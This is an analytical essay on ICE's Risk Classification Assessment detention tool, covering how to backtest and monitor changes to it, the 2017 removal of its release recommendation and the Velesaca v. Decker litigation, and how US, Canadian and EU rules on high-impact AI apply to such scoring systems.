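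Missing assessments are a more serious problem at ICE. According to HSToday, the agency did not complete an RCA for 43 percent of the people it detained in fiscal year 2022, or for 33 percent in 2023. In 2023 the New York and Newark offices completed all of theirs, while Houston completed 31 percent and Denver 25 percent. A backtest on the completed assessments would include everyone detained in New York but only a quarter of those detained in Denver. If Denver's officers mostly assessed people whose cases seemed difficult, even that quarter would be unrepresentative. The agency could fill in the missing assessments from criminal and immigration records, but it would lack the interview answers about family and housing.

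### A worked example with 1,000 cases

In this invented example, an agency backtests a new version of its tool on 1,000 cases in which the law allows either release or detention. The agency has lowered some public safety thresholds and given more credit for family ties. In the table, each row is an old recommendation and each column a new one. In each entry, the number in parentheses shows how many of those people officers released under the old rules.

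| Old recommendation | New: release | New: referral | New: detain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 180 (140) | 80 (32) | 40 (8) | 300 (180) |
| Referral | 20 (12) | 110 (50) | 70 (18) | 200 (80) |
| Detain | 0 | 30 (14) | 470 (36) | 500 (50) |
| Total | 200 (152) | 220 (96) | 580 (62) | 1,000 (310) |

The new rules change the tool's output for 240 people, making it harsher for 190 and more lenient for 50. The hypothetical driver from the first section, whom ICE's 2014 rules moved from release to referral, would be one of the 80 people counted in the middle of the top row.

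Under the old rules, officers detained 120 of the 300 people the tool recommended releasing and released 50 of the 500 it recommended detaining. Those 170 overrides were 17 percent of all 1,000 cases, including referrals. If officers made the same decisions under the new rules, there would be 110 overrides, or 11 percent. An agency that looked only at the override rate would approve the change.

The people most at risk are the 58 whom officers had released and who face harsher recommendations under the new rules (32, 8 and 18 in the table). Another 24 people whom officers had detained face more lenient ones. If officers respond only to changes in the recommendations for these two groups, the number detained could rise from 690 to as many as 748 or fall to as few as 666.

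The agency can narrow this range only by assuming how much officers defer to the tool. The next table compares three such assumptions. In the first, officers ignore the new recommendations. In the second, they reverse half of the decisions that the new recommendations newly contradict. In the third, they reverse half of those decisions only when the tool now recommends detention, which is closer to how ICE's officers behaved in 2017.

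| | Old rules | New rules, no deference | New rules, deference both ways | New rules, deference toward detention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher overrides | 120 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| More lenient overrides | 50 | 62 | 49 | 49 |
| Referrals | 200 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Override rate, referrals included | 17.0% | 11.0% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| People detained | 690 | 690 | 707 | 719 |

The override rate improves in all three cases, while detention stays the same or rises. Deference also makes the override rate look better, because an officer who gives in to the tool and detains someone is no longer overriding it.

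### Checking groups and setting limits

The agency should then repeat the table for each group it has reason to worry about. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people come from one country, and 90 of the 190 harsher changes affect them. The harsher changes then affect 30 percent of that group, compared with 14 percent of everyone else. A rule can have this effect without mentioning nationality. For example, the agency may have added points for driving without a license, and people from that country may mostly live in states that refuse licenses to people without legal status.

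Outside researchers lacked the demographic data to do this for the RCA, but ICE could have done at least part of it, since the supervisor's screen shows each person's age and nationality. Small groups need more cases, because two changed recommendations in a group of 12 make a difference of 17 percentage points.

The agency should decide which results would stop the change before it sees any of them. The agency in the example might set these limits:

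- Detention may not rise by more than 10 people per 1,000 if officers reverse half of the decisions the tool has moved against, in both directions.
- No large group may receive harsher recommendations at more than twice the rate of everyone else.
- Referrals may not rise by more than 3 percentage points.

The change would exceed two of these limits. Detention would rise by 17 people per 1,000, and people from the one country would receive harsher recommendations at 2.1 times the rate of everyone else. Referrals would rise by 2 points, which is within the limit.

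The numbers in such limits are policy choices, and another agency could reasonably choose different ones. A change that breaks a limit might still be right if good data on outcomes support it, but the official who approves it should have to explain the decision in writing. Without limits set in advance, people who have spent months on a new version will usually find a reason to accept whatever the backtest shows.

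### Measuring the response

Once the change takes effect, the agency should publish monthly counts of harsher overrides, more lenient overrides, referrals and final detention decisions, rather than a single override rate. It should also count the people it detained without a completed assessment or a supervisor's approval, since nobody can record an override in those cases.

Raw counts can't separate the tool's effect from a change in whom the agency arrests, and comparing people at the same risk level doesn't help if the new version has redefined the levels. The agency can avoid this problem by continuing to run the old version on every new case, without showing officers the result, to identify which new arrivals would have received a different recommendation before the change.

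In the example, officers had detained 48 of the 80 people who moved from release to referral, or 60 percent. Suppose that among new arrivals of the same kind, they detain 80 percent. Meanwhile, detention rises from 70 to 75 percent among people who get the same recommendation from both versions. Something other than the new recommendations, perhaps a stricter enforcement policy, probably accounts for about 5 points. The estimated effect of losing the release recommendation is the difference between the two increases:

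(80 − 60) − (75 − 70) = 15 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the enforcement policy would have affected both groups equally. The result would be misleading if headquarters had also told officers that month to be stricter with traffic offenders, who are concentrated among the people the new rules moved.

Comparing against people whose recommendations stayed the same would also mislead if the new version changed how officers treat everyone. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* questions the usual assumption that a recommendation in one case has no effect on the decision in the next. For example, a judge who sees the tool make mistakes may start to distrust it in every case. If the new version also makes officers stricter with those people, subtracting that increase in strictness hides part of the new version's effect.

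### Comparing dates and offices

An agency can avoid this problem by switching whole offices at different times. It might choose 12 of its 24 field offices at random to adopt the new version in March and have the rest wait until September. If detention rises from 70 to 76 percent in the early offices and from 70 to 72 percent in those still waiting, the new version probably added about 4 percentage points. This estimate includes any change in how officers treat people whose recommendation stayed the same.

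The order has to be random. If offices volunteer, the first to switch will probably be those that already agree with the change.

The agency could also vary the share of cases that use the new version, with some offices using it for every case, some for half and some for none. Comparing the offices would show whether officers follow the tool more readily when it is used in every case. Economists use this design to study help for job seekers, since helping one person find work may take a job from another. They assign a different share of people to receive help in each local labor market. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* recommends treating each judge as a separate market in the same way, and notes that researchers have rarely done so.

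With only 24 offices, a single unusual one can distort the result. Officers in Houston told the inspector general that each field office could "do things their way," according to HSToday. An agency can reduce this distortion by pairing offices with similar past detention rates and randomly choosing which office in each pair switches first.

If an agency changes the tool everywhere at once, it has to compare decisions just before and just after the change, using regression discontinuity in time as Hausman did for the 2017 removal. It should avoid issuing new enforcement instructions in the same weeks, since they could also affect decisions. It should also keep the old version ready so that it can switch back within a day if the monthly counts break one of its limits.

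### The missing-outcome problem

These comparisons show whether a change leads to more detention, but not whether the extra detention is justified. That depends on how many of the extra people detained would have fled or committed a crime if released, which nobody can observe because detention prevents both.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same score. The agency releases 300 of them, and 30 of those fail to appear at a hearing, a rate of 10 percent. The other 700 stay in detention. If officers released the safest people, the rate among the 700 would have been higher than 10 percent, but the records can't show how much higher. In general, if an agency releases a share *r* of the people with a given score, and a share *q* of those released fail to appear, the rate for the whole group if everyone were released lies between

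*rq* and *rq* + (1 − *r*).

In the example, *r* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1, so the true rate is between 3 and 73 percent. The range widens as the agency releases fewer people. At a release rate of 5 percent, roughly the level ICE reached after June 2017, the range is at least 95 percentage points wide. A tool that recommends detention for almost everyone therefore removes most of the evidence that could show it is wrong.

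Mistaken releases are also easier to see in the records than mistaken detentions. If a released person disappears, the file shows a missed hearing and the name of the officer who approved the release, whereas the file of a detainee who would have attended every hearing shows nothing unusual. So an agency that adjusts its tool only in response to visible mistakes will keep making it harsher.

### Comparing lenient and strict officers

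An agency can recover some of the missing outcomes if its supervisors differ in leniency and receive similar cases, for example because cases go to whoever is on shift. Suppose a strict supervisor releases 300 of 1,000 people, and 30 of them fail to appear. A more lenient colleague in the same office releases 400 of 1,000 similar people, and 46 fail to appear. The lenient supervisor released 100 more people, which led to 16 more failures to appear, so the rate among the additional people is

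(46 − 30) / (400 − 300) = 16 percent.

The strict supervisor would have detained these people, so the comparison provides outcomes that are missing from that supervisor's own records. The agency can then compare the 16 percent with its detention threshold. Releasing these people is right if the threshold is 20 percent but wrong if it is 10 percent.

The calculation works only if the two supervisors receive comparable people. Supervisors in Houston and New York don't, so the comparison has to stay within one office. It also assumes that the lenient supervisor releases everyone the strict one would release, plus some others. If the two instead disagree about who is dangerous, the 16 percent doesn't describe any particular group. The calculation also gives no information about people whom every supervisor detains.

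An agency could get better evidence by releasing a few randomly chosen people near the threshold whom it would otherwise have detained. Some would probably flee, and officials would have trouble defending those releases in public. Agencies accept similar uncertainty whenever they move a threshold without testing the change, but that uncertainty attracts less attention.

### Bond rulings as an outside check

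Immigration judges sometimes grant bond to people whom ICE has detained. If those people pay and go home, ICE can see whether some of the people it wanted to keep in detention attend their hearings. Judges don't see the RCA assessment, so their rulings don't simply copy the tool's recommendation.

An agency can use the rulings to examine a particular change. Suppose it detains 600 people for whom the new version is harsher, 200 of them ask for a bond hearing, and judges grant bond to 120 of those, or 60 percent. If the rate is only 45 percent for detained people whose recommendation stayed the same, the change probably affects people whom judges, as officials outside the agency, consider safer.

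The rulings cover only people who asked. In the example, if everyone had asked, judges would have granted bond to between 120 and 520 of the 600 people (20 to 87 percent). The people who ask may have better cases, and they are more likely to have a lawyer. People on bond also lose money if they flee, so their good attendance doesn't prove that they would attend without one. The check works best as a warning, because a low rate of bond grants among people newly recommended for detention doesn't prove the change was right. Judges can share the officers' assumptions.

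### The June 2024 audit

The earlier figures on releases against the tool's advice come from the inspector general's June 2024 audit, which covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The audit counted 11,754 such releases out of 339,478 recommendations to detain, and found poor justifications for 71 percent of a sample.

HSToday's account of the audit does not mention a corresponding test of people whom ICE detained without a recommendation to detain them. Nor does it mention any test of whether the recommendations were accurate or what the released people did next. By this account, the audit treated the tool's recommendation to detain as the standard and release as the departure that needed explaining.

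The published totals suggest that the auditors could also have examined cases in which ICE detained people the tool had not recommended detaining. ICE completed an assessment for about 337,900 of the people it detained in those two years. Of the people the tool recommended detaining, ICE kept about 327,700 in custody. If both counts cover the same population, ICE detained roughly 10,200 people without a detention recommendation, nearly as many as the releases the auditors examined. Most of them were probably referrals, since ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017. The estimate is rough because a small mismatch between the two counts would change it a lot.

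An audit that sampled detentions after a referral could have checked whether supervisors explained why they detained someone the tool had rated low risk.

The releases were less alarming than the audit's concern with high-risk people might suggest. ICE rated 11,608 of the 11,754 people as high flight risks, but only 328, or 2.8 percent, as high risks to public safety. If the flight score still depended mostly on date of entry, as it had in 2015, many of the people the auditors treated as likely to flee may simply have been recent arrivals.

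If the sample was random and representative, officers failed to explain about 8,400 releases. The auditors were right to criticize this, since nobody can review a decision without knowing the reason for it. But how well an officer explains a release doesn't show whether it was the right decision. The auditors could have learned more by comparing how often people with well and poorly justified releases attended their hearings.

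The inspector general recommended that ICE put an office in charge of the RCA and adopt a formal policy on when to complete it and how to justify decisions, especially those that depart from its advice. ICE agreed to both. The inspector general has since closed the policy recommendation, but federal records still list the one about a responsible office as open.

It would be useful to make an office responsible for keeping the log and running the backtests. The rule on justifications would add work mainly to releases, unless officers also had to explain each decision to detain someone after a referral. In its 2015 audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General at least asked whether the tool itself was effective.

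### US rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The rules presume that tools are high-impact if they assess the risk of individuals in law enforcement, or of foreign nationals in immigration and detention matters. A tool is not exempt just because a person makes the final decision.

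An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system for harm, train its staff, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

The rules also require an agency to reassess a system after a "significant modification," meaning an update that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A change that gives 240 of 1,000 people a different recommendation would almost certainly qualify, but a change to one rare offense code might not. The rules don't require a backtest or separate counts of harsher and more lenient overrides, so an agency could comply while still judging its tool by the override rate.

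Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the systems. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies about the deadline and found that some had complied, some had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed it. DHS posted its updated inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection had reclassified an identity tool for travelers as not high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the risk management information it had published about the tool.

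Like relabelling a recommendation, reclassifying a system can improve an agency's compliance record without changing how the system treats anyone. In January, FedScoop counted 51 active DHS uses listed as high-impact and 46 more that the department had presumed high-impact and then decided were not. Some of those decisions may well be right. For example, DHS explained that staff use one visa database only as an advanced search function. But outsiders can't assess a decision if the agency doesn't give its reason.

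The RCA may fall outside these rules. They exclude systems whose behavior comes only from rules that people have defined, and the RCA adds up points that officials chose and looks up the result in a table. Even a very simple system can count as AI under the rules, so the exclusion depends on where the weights came from. People still defined the rules if ICE's staff picked new weights after comparing the tool's recommendations with officers' decisions, but the exclusion would be much harder to claim if software had calculated the weights from those decisions.

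The rules also exclude systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. This exclusion does not seem to cover a tool fitted to officers' past decisions, though an agency might argue that it does. Such a tool also makes recommendations for new people whose facts match no earlier case.

Until 2026, ICE used the Hurricane Score to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to evade detection while living in the community during their cases. ICE listed the tool as high-impact AI before FedScoop reported that ICE had retired it. If the RCA is excluded, the federal testing rules covered a score for people ICE had already released, but not the score used to help decide whether to release them.

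### Canada and the European Union

Canada's directive on automated decision-making avoids this gap by defining systems according to what they do. As issued in 2019, it covered technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgment, explicitly including rule-based systems, so it would have applied to a Canadian version of the RCA. It also required departments to update their impact assessment whenever a system's function or scope changed. Green wrote in 2021 that federal agencies using high-risk systems also had to have a human make the final decision. ICE would already meet that requirement, but it does little when officers usually follow the tool's recommendations.

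The European Union's AI Act lists law enforcement and migration among its high-risk areas. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main duties for systems in these areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, draft guidelines would use a system's intended purpose to decide whether it is high-risk, and would not exempt a system just because a human is involved.

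An older system can keep operating without meeting the new requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly after they take effect. If it does, all the requirements apply, including a formal compliance assessment. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Between the date the requirements take effect and that deadline, an agency that rewrites its tool will face more scrutiny than one that leaves it alone. That should discourage careless rewrites, but it also gives agencies a reason to delay useful corrections or describe large changes as small ones.

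The Act requires developers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. The 2026 regulation also now allows agencies that use high-risk systems, not only the companies that build them, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct discrimination, under strict limits and only when other data isn't sufficient. An agency could, for example, break a backtest down by ethnicity.

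It is uncertain whether the Act would cover a points score like the RCA. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude both software that only carries out rules written by people and basic data processing that follows fixed instructions. But they include "expert systems," which apply knowledge encoded by specialists, and give early medical diagnosis programs as an example. Such a program draws a conclusion from a patient's symptoms, much as the RCA does from a person's record.

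The exclusion seems to fit the RCA better, because the tool only adds points and uses a lookup table. An agency shouldn't rely on the exclusion, though, because the guidelines aren't binding, they don't automatically include or exclude any type of system, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. If an agency used machine learning to derive new weights from its officers' past decisions, its tool would be more likely to count as AI than if staff had set the weights by hand to match those decisions, even if both versions recommended detaining the same people.

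## Reversing a change: disclosure, lawsuits and later policy

ICE removed the release recommendation from the RCA overnight in June 2017 and had not restored it almost five years later. By then a federal judge had ordered ICE's New York office to return to its earlier practices, and a new president had taken office. People who wanted to undo the change first had to find out exactly what ICE had done.

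### Getting the rules and the data

Koulish and another professor, Mark Noferi, began requesting RCA records under the Freedom of Information Act in 2011. ICE eventually sent them short printouts of individual assessments from Baltimore. These showed each person's risk levels and the tool's recommendation, but not how the tool had reached them.

In the fall of 2014, Koulish, Noferi, Evans and two colleagues made five more requests, for the scoring rules, the rules on mandatory detention, the definition of a special vulnerability, and case summaries from the whole country and from one field office. DHS said it had no records relevant to the first two requests, although every field office was using the tool.

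A law firm took the case for free, and the group sued DHS in Minnesota. The two sides signed a settlement on January 19, 2017, the day before President Trump's first inauguration, so that a change of government lawyers could not delay it or reopen its terms. According to Evans and Koulish, the group then had to challenge DHS's compliance with the settlement, and the group's lawyer was still writing to the government about this in April 2018.

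By then, the rules they had fought to obtain were out of date. Their detailed description of the scoring ends in October 2016, and ICE rewrote the tool eight months later. This kind of disclosure lags behind the software because a request covers only records that already exist.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE about the 2017 change in July 2018. After months with almost no response, it sued in December. The suit produced records of the New York decisions that Hausman later analyzed, which run to September 2019. Outsiders therefore waited more than two years for detailed figures on what had happened to people after the change.

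The people in detention could not have discovered the change themselves. The Intercept reported that ICE gave them a form stating only that it had decided to detain them. The form omitted their risk levels and the tool's recommendation. ICE also had no internal process for challenging the decision.

### The class action over the New York office

On February 28, 2020, Jose Velesaca, a detained man, sued on behalf of everyone in the same position in New York. Lawyers from the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender organization, represented him. The suit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, alleged that since mid-2017 ICE's New York office, headed by Thomas Decker, had followed an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody.

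The main evidence was the release rate for people whom ICE itself had rated low risk. The office released about 47 percent of them from 2013 to June 2017. For the period after that, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Velesaca v. Decker*, quotes the complaint's figure of 3 percent, while The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) gives 4 percent. The difference is probably rounding, since Hausman's counts come to 3.6 percent for June 2017 to the end of 2018.

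The drop from 47 percent exaggerates the effect of the software change, because the release rate had already fallen to 21 percent in the first five months of 2017. This mattered less for the lawsuit than it would for a study of the software, because the plaintiffs had to show that the office was no longer deciding case by case, whatever the cause. A release rate of 3 or 4 percent among the lowest-risk people is strong evidence of that.

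The Intercept, citing the same data, reported that the share of low-risk people whom the algorithm recommended detaining rose from 53 to 97 percent. Those figures are almost certainly the shares whom officers detained, often after a referral, so correcting the tool alone might not have freed these people.

The Intercept also reported that the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendations in less than 1 percent of cases since 2017. That was an excellent result by the measure ICE had once offered the inspector general. But according to the complaint, immigration judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people ICE had detained.

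The plaintiffs argued that section 1226(a) of the immigration code, the main law on discretionary detention, entitles each person to an individual decision within 48 hours of arrest. They also claimed violations of due process, the law on how agencies adopt rules, and a law against disability discrimination. They mainly wanted a real decision in each case, even if the decision was to detain the person.

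ICE mainly argued that the no-release policy did not exist and that its officers were using their discretion. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not exhausted their administrative remedies and were not challenging a final agency action. But ICE conceded that a no-release policy would conflict with immigration law, at least if adopted without public rulemaking. Much of the case therefore depended on whether the office had such a policy.

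Judge Alvin Hellerstein sided with the plaintiffs at the end of March. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) barred the New York director from applying release practices stricter than those in use before June 6, 2017. He explained the decision more fully in May, in his *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. He concluded that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove the policy existed, and he found the rise in detention rates persuasive evidence.

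ICE asked Hellerstein to clarify or amend the order. He refused, and gave the office until June 5 to decide again on everyone it was holding on April 10 under the discretionary law, except those an immigration judge had already considered. ICE appealed in July and withdrew the appeal in October.

In December 2020 the plaintiffs went back to court. According to their account, the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, an ICE official had testified that the office had not changed any substantive policy or practice to comply. The office was also still using the 2017 version of the tool. The plaintiffs asked the judge to order ICE to bring back the earlier version. ICE opposed the motion, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records no ruling on it before settlement talks began in 2021.

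The injunction's wording left room for this dispute. It covered "practices or policies" but did not mention the RCA, so ICE could argue that it did not apply to the software. It was also directed at the head of one field office, who presumably had no power to rewrite a program that every field office used.

### The 2022 settlement and the missing recommendation

The two sides settled in March 2022. In the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), the New York office still denied ever having had a no-release policy but promised not to adopt one. It agreed that for three years it would make an individual decision for each person it held under the discretionary law, consider disabilities, and consider what the person could pay when setting a bond.

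The settlement also shows that ICE had not restored the release recommendation by then, more than a year into the Biden administration. It required ICE to tell its New York officers that the tool, as programmed at the time, could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Because the tool could not recommend release or bond, officers were to remember that both were always available. The settlement left ICE free to change the software again in either direction.

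The last version known to have recommended release is therefore the one ICE retired on June 5, 2017. It is unclear whether ICE added the recommendation back after March 2022. The settlement gave the plaintiffs' lawyers quarterly data on each recommendation, the officer's and supervisor's responses, and the final decision, but a protective order restricts how they can use it.

Those lawyers returned to court in March 2025, as the three years were ending. The office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's No Release Policy Is Back in Effect in New York*. On August 7, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. The table shows the figures Newsday reported from the ruling.

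| Period | Released without bond | Offered bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The office released even fewer people after the settlement than before the lawsuit. The real decline is probably steeper than the table shows, because the earlier figures appear to include many people whom the law required ICE to detain, while ICE's reports under the settlement covered only people it could have released.

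Nearly all of the last period fell under President Biden, so new leadership in Washington did not bring back the old practice either.

The settlement also tried to fix the RCA's unequal paperwork by requiring New York officers to complete a worksheet in every case and note their main considerations, whichever way they decided. Releases did not recover, so the extra work of an override was probably not what had kept them low, though officers may have filled in the worksheets by rote.

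Hellerstein ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the order also extended monitoring by one day for every day the office remained out of compliance. But one of those lawyers told City Limits, a New York news site, that it wasn't clear what compliance would look like.

### Ordering better decisions or different software

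Both the injunction and the settlement regulated the office's decisions but not the software. There is a good argument for this approach, since people are legally entitled to an individual decision rather than a favorable output from the tool, and an order on decisions still applies when officers ignore it. Supervisors in New York rejected most of the tool's release recommendations in early 2017, so an order that only restored those recommendations could have left most low-risk people in detention.

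Violations are hard to prove. An officer who has already decided to detain everyone can still fill in a form for each person, and a judge reading one form can rarely tell. The settlement did not allow the court to hear challenges to individual decisions, though lawyers could use the worksheets as evidence of a wider failure if they had enough cases to show a pattern.

A court can check software much faster. It could order ICE to run 20 invented people through the tool, including several with no criminal record and strong family ties, and file the results, which would show the same day whether the tool recommended release for any of them. The order could also cover other field offices if the court had authority over ICE headquarters. The drawback is that a judge would be supervising a scoring system, and ICE might need permission for a routine correction, such as adding an offense code.

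ICE officers released about half as many people after the 2017 change, which is a good reason for an order to cover the software as well as the decisions. Under the settlement, however, the options stayed missing from the tool and officers were told to remember them, which did not noticeably help.

### The 2025 policy on mandatory detention

In July 2025 ICE instructed its agents to deny bond to anyone who had entered the country without inspection, according to Law & Crime's *Judge tears into ICE for 'pretextual' abuse of power and 'villainy'*. These people stay in detention until their cases end unless ICE grants parole, a rarer form of release. ICE reads a law about people seeking admission to the United States as covering people who crossed the border unlawfully years ago. Opponents of this reading say that people already living in the country fall under a different law, which makes detention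 discretionary.

Most courts have agreed with the opponents. Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, counted more than 500 federal judges who had ruled against the administration, in about 20,000 cases. By September 2026, nine of the 11 federal appeals courts to consider the question had rejected ICE's reading. The other two had accepted it, and one of them covers Texas and Louisiana, where ICE holds thousands of people.

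DHS said it was confident in its legal position and asked the Supreme Court to review a decision from another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit. The Supreme Court will decide the issue, according to a November 17 report, *Can ICE hold detainees indefinitely?* (Augustine, 2026).

The outcome will determine how much the RCA's thresholds matter. Suppose the hypothetical driver from the first section crossed the border without inspection. If his detention is mandatory, every version of the tool recommends detaining him without bond, so restoring an old threshold wouldn't help him. If he instead overstayed a visa, the 2025 policy doesn't cover him because an officer inspected him at the border, and his score can still affect the recommendation.

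The same reasoning applies to the whole caseload. Let *m* be the share of people whose detention is mandatory, and suppose a new threshold raises detention by *d* percentage points among everyone else. Overall detention then rises by

(1 − *m*)*d*.

An effect of 10 points among people in discretionary detention becomes 4 points overall if detention is mandatory for 60 percent of the caseload, and 1 point if it is mandatory for 90 percent. Restoring a more lenient threshold has a correspondingly small benefit.

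ICE's reading would also reduce the number of people protected by the New York settlement, which covers only those held under the discretionary law. The office could comply fully and still refuse to consider release for anyone it had moved into the mandatory group. If the Supreme Court rejects that reading, many of these people will return to discretionary detention, and the RCA's scores will matter to them again. Unless ICE has changed the RCA since 2022, the tool will still be unable to recommend releasing them.

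### ICE's authority to set detention policy

ICE can reasonably argue that it should be free to change the RCA. Congress gave it discretion over these detentions. Even under the settlement, nobody is guaranteed a particular outcome, and the person has to satisfy the officer that he or she is neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Voters choose presidents partly for their immigration policies, and ICE can use a tool to put a new policy into effect in 24 field offices on the same day. A court that froze the 2016 rules would hold one administration to its predecessor's enforcement priorities.

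That argument justifies ICE being strict, but it doesn't justify officers no longer deciding individual cases. ICE recognized this difference in its concession in *Velesaca*. The argument is also weaker when the agency changes policy without telling the public, as ICE did in 2017, because an agency that wants credit for carrying out voters' wishes should let them see what it has done.

Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, suggests that automated tools with proper safeguards could protect everyday immigration decisions from political interference. The RCA is a discouraging example, as Frankel partly acknowledges. Headquarters could influence every field office with one edit to the tool, which is easier than persuading hundreds of supervisors.

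A tool would offer that protection only if it were harder for officials to change. For example, ICE might have to publish any new threshold and invite comments before adopting it. The same requirement would also slow down an administration trying to reverse a harmful change, so it would need an exception for plain legal errors.

### Restoring an earlier version

An agency reversing a change has to choose which earlier version it wants, and it needs a complete copy. The 2020 injunction referred to the practices in use just before June 6, 2017. As far as the released rules show, the software version from that time would restore the recommendation to release but not the recommendation of bond, which ICE had removed in 2015. It would also keep the flight risk penalty for entering unlawfully after January 1, 2014, almost 13 years ago.

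Going back to the first version would restore bond, but it would also bring back the error on expedited removal. The agency is better off reversing changes one at a time, which is much easier if it has logged each one.

The New York figures allow a rough comparison between restoring only the release recommendation and restoring the old flight scores as well. In 2018 the office rated 163 people low risk on both scales and released five, counting bond as release. If restoring the recommendation had brought back the 21 percent release rate of early 2017, the office would have released about 34. If the old flight scores had also been restored, and the mix of arrests had been the same as in early 2017, about 500 people would have had two low ratings, and the office would have released roughly 100 of them. These estimates rest on guesses about how officers would respond, but they suggest that restoring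 the recommendation alone would lead to far fewer releases than restoring both.

The New York director probably lacked the authority to make the change, so a reversal also needs a named official at headquarters who can order the new release, set its date and answer for the result.

New software does not help people already in detention, so the agency has to review their cases. Hellerstein's May 2020 order required this, but only for people who were still in custody that April and whose cases no immigration judge had considered. It did not help people ICE had already deported.

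A backtest can identify the cases to reopen. In the example from the previous section, 190 of 1,000 people received harsher recommendations under the new rules. If officers deferred only to recommendations that had become harsher, in the way that example assumed, they would detain 161 of the 190. Only 29 of those would have gone free under the old rules, but the file doesn't show which ones, so the agency would have to review all 161.

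Officers who didn't make the original decision should review it without seeing the recommendation that may have influenced it. Otherwise they may simply confirm the first decision.

Finally, the agency has to check whether officers go back to releasing people. Judges in Kentucky and Texas became more lenient but then drifted back to their old habits, and in New York, officers' habit of detaining people outlasted an injunction, a settlement and a change of president. The agency should decide in advance what release rate it expects under the restored rules and compare it with the actual rate every few months.

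This doesn't take many cases. One release in the 14 months to February 2025, at a reported detention rate of 99.8 percent, implies roughly 500 decisions, or about 105 every three months. If each person had even a 5 percent chance of release, the probability of no releases in three months would be

0.95<sup>105</sup> ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. Since there was only one release in the whole period, at least one of the first two quarters of 2024 had none. ICE could have spotted the problem by that summer, a year before the court ruled.
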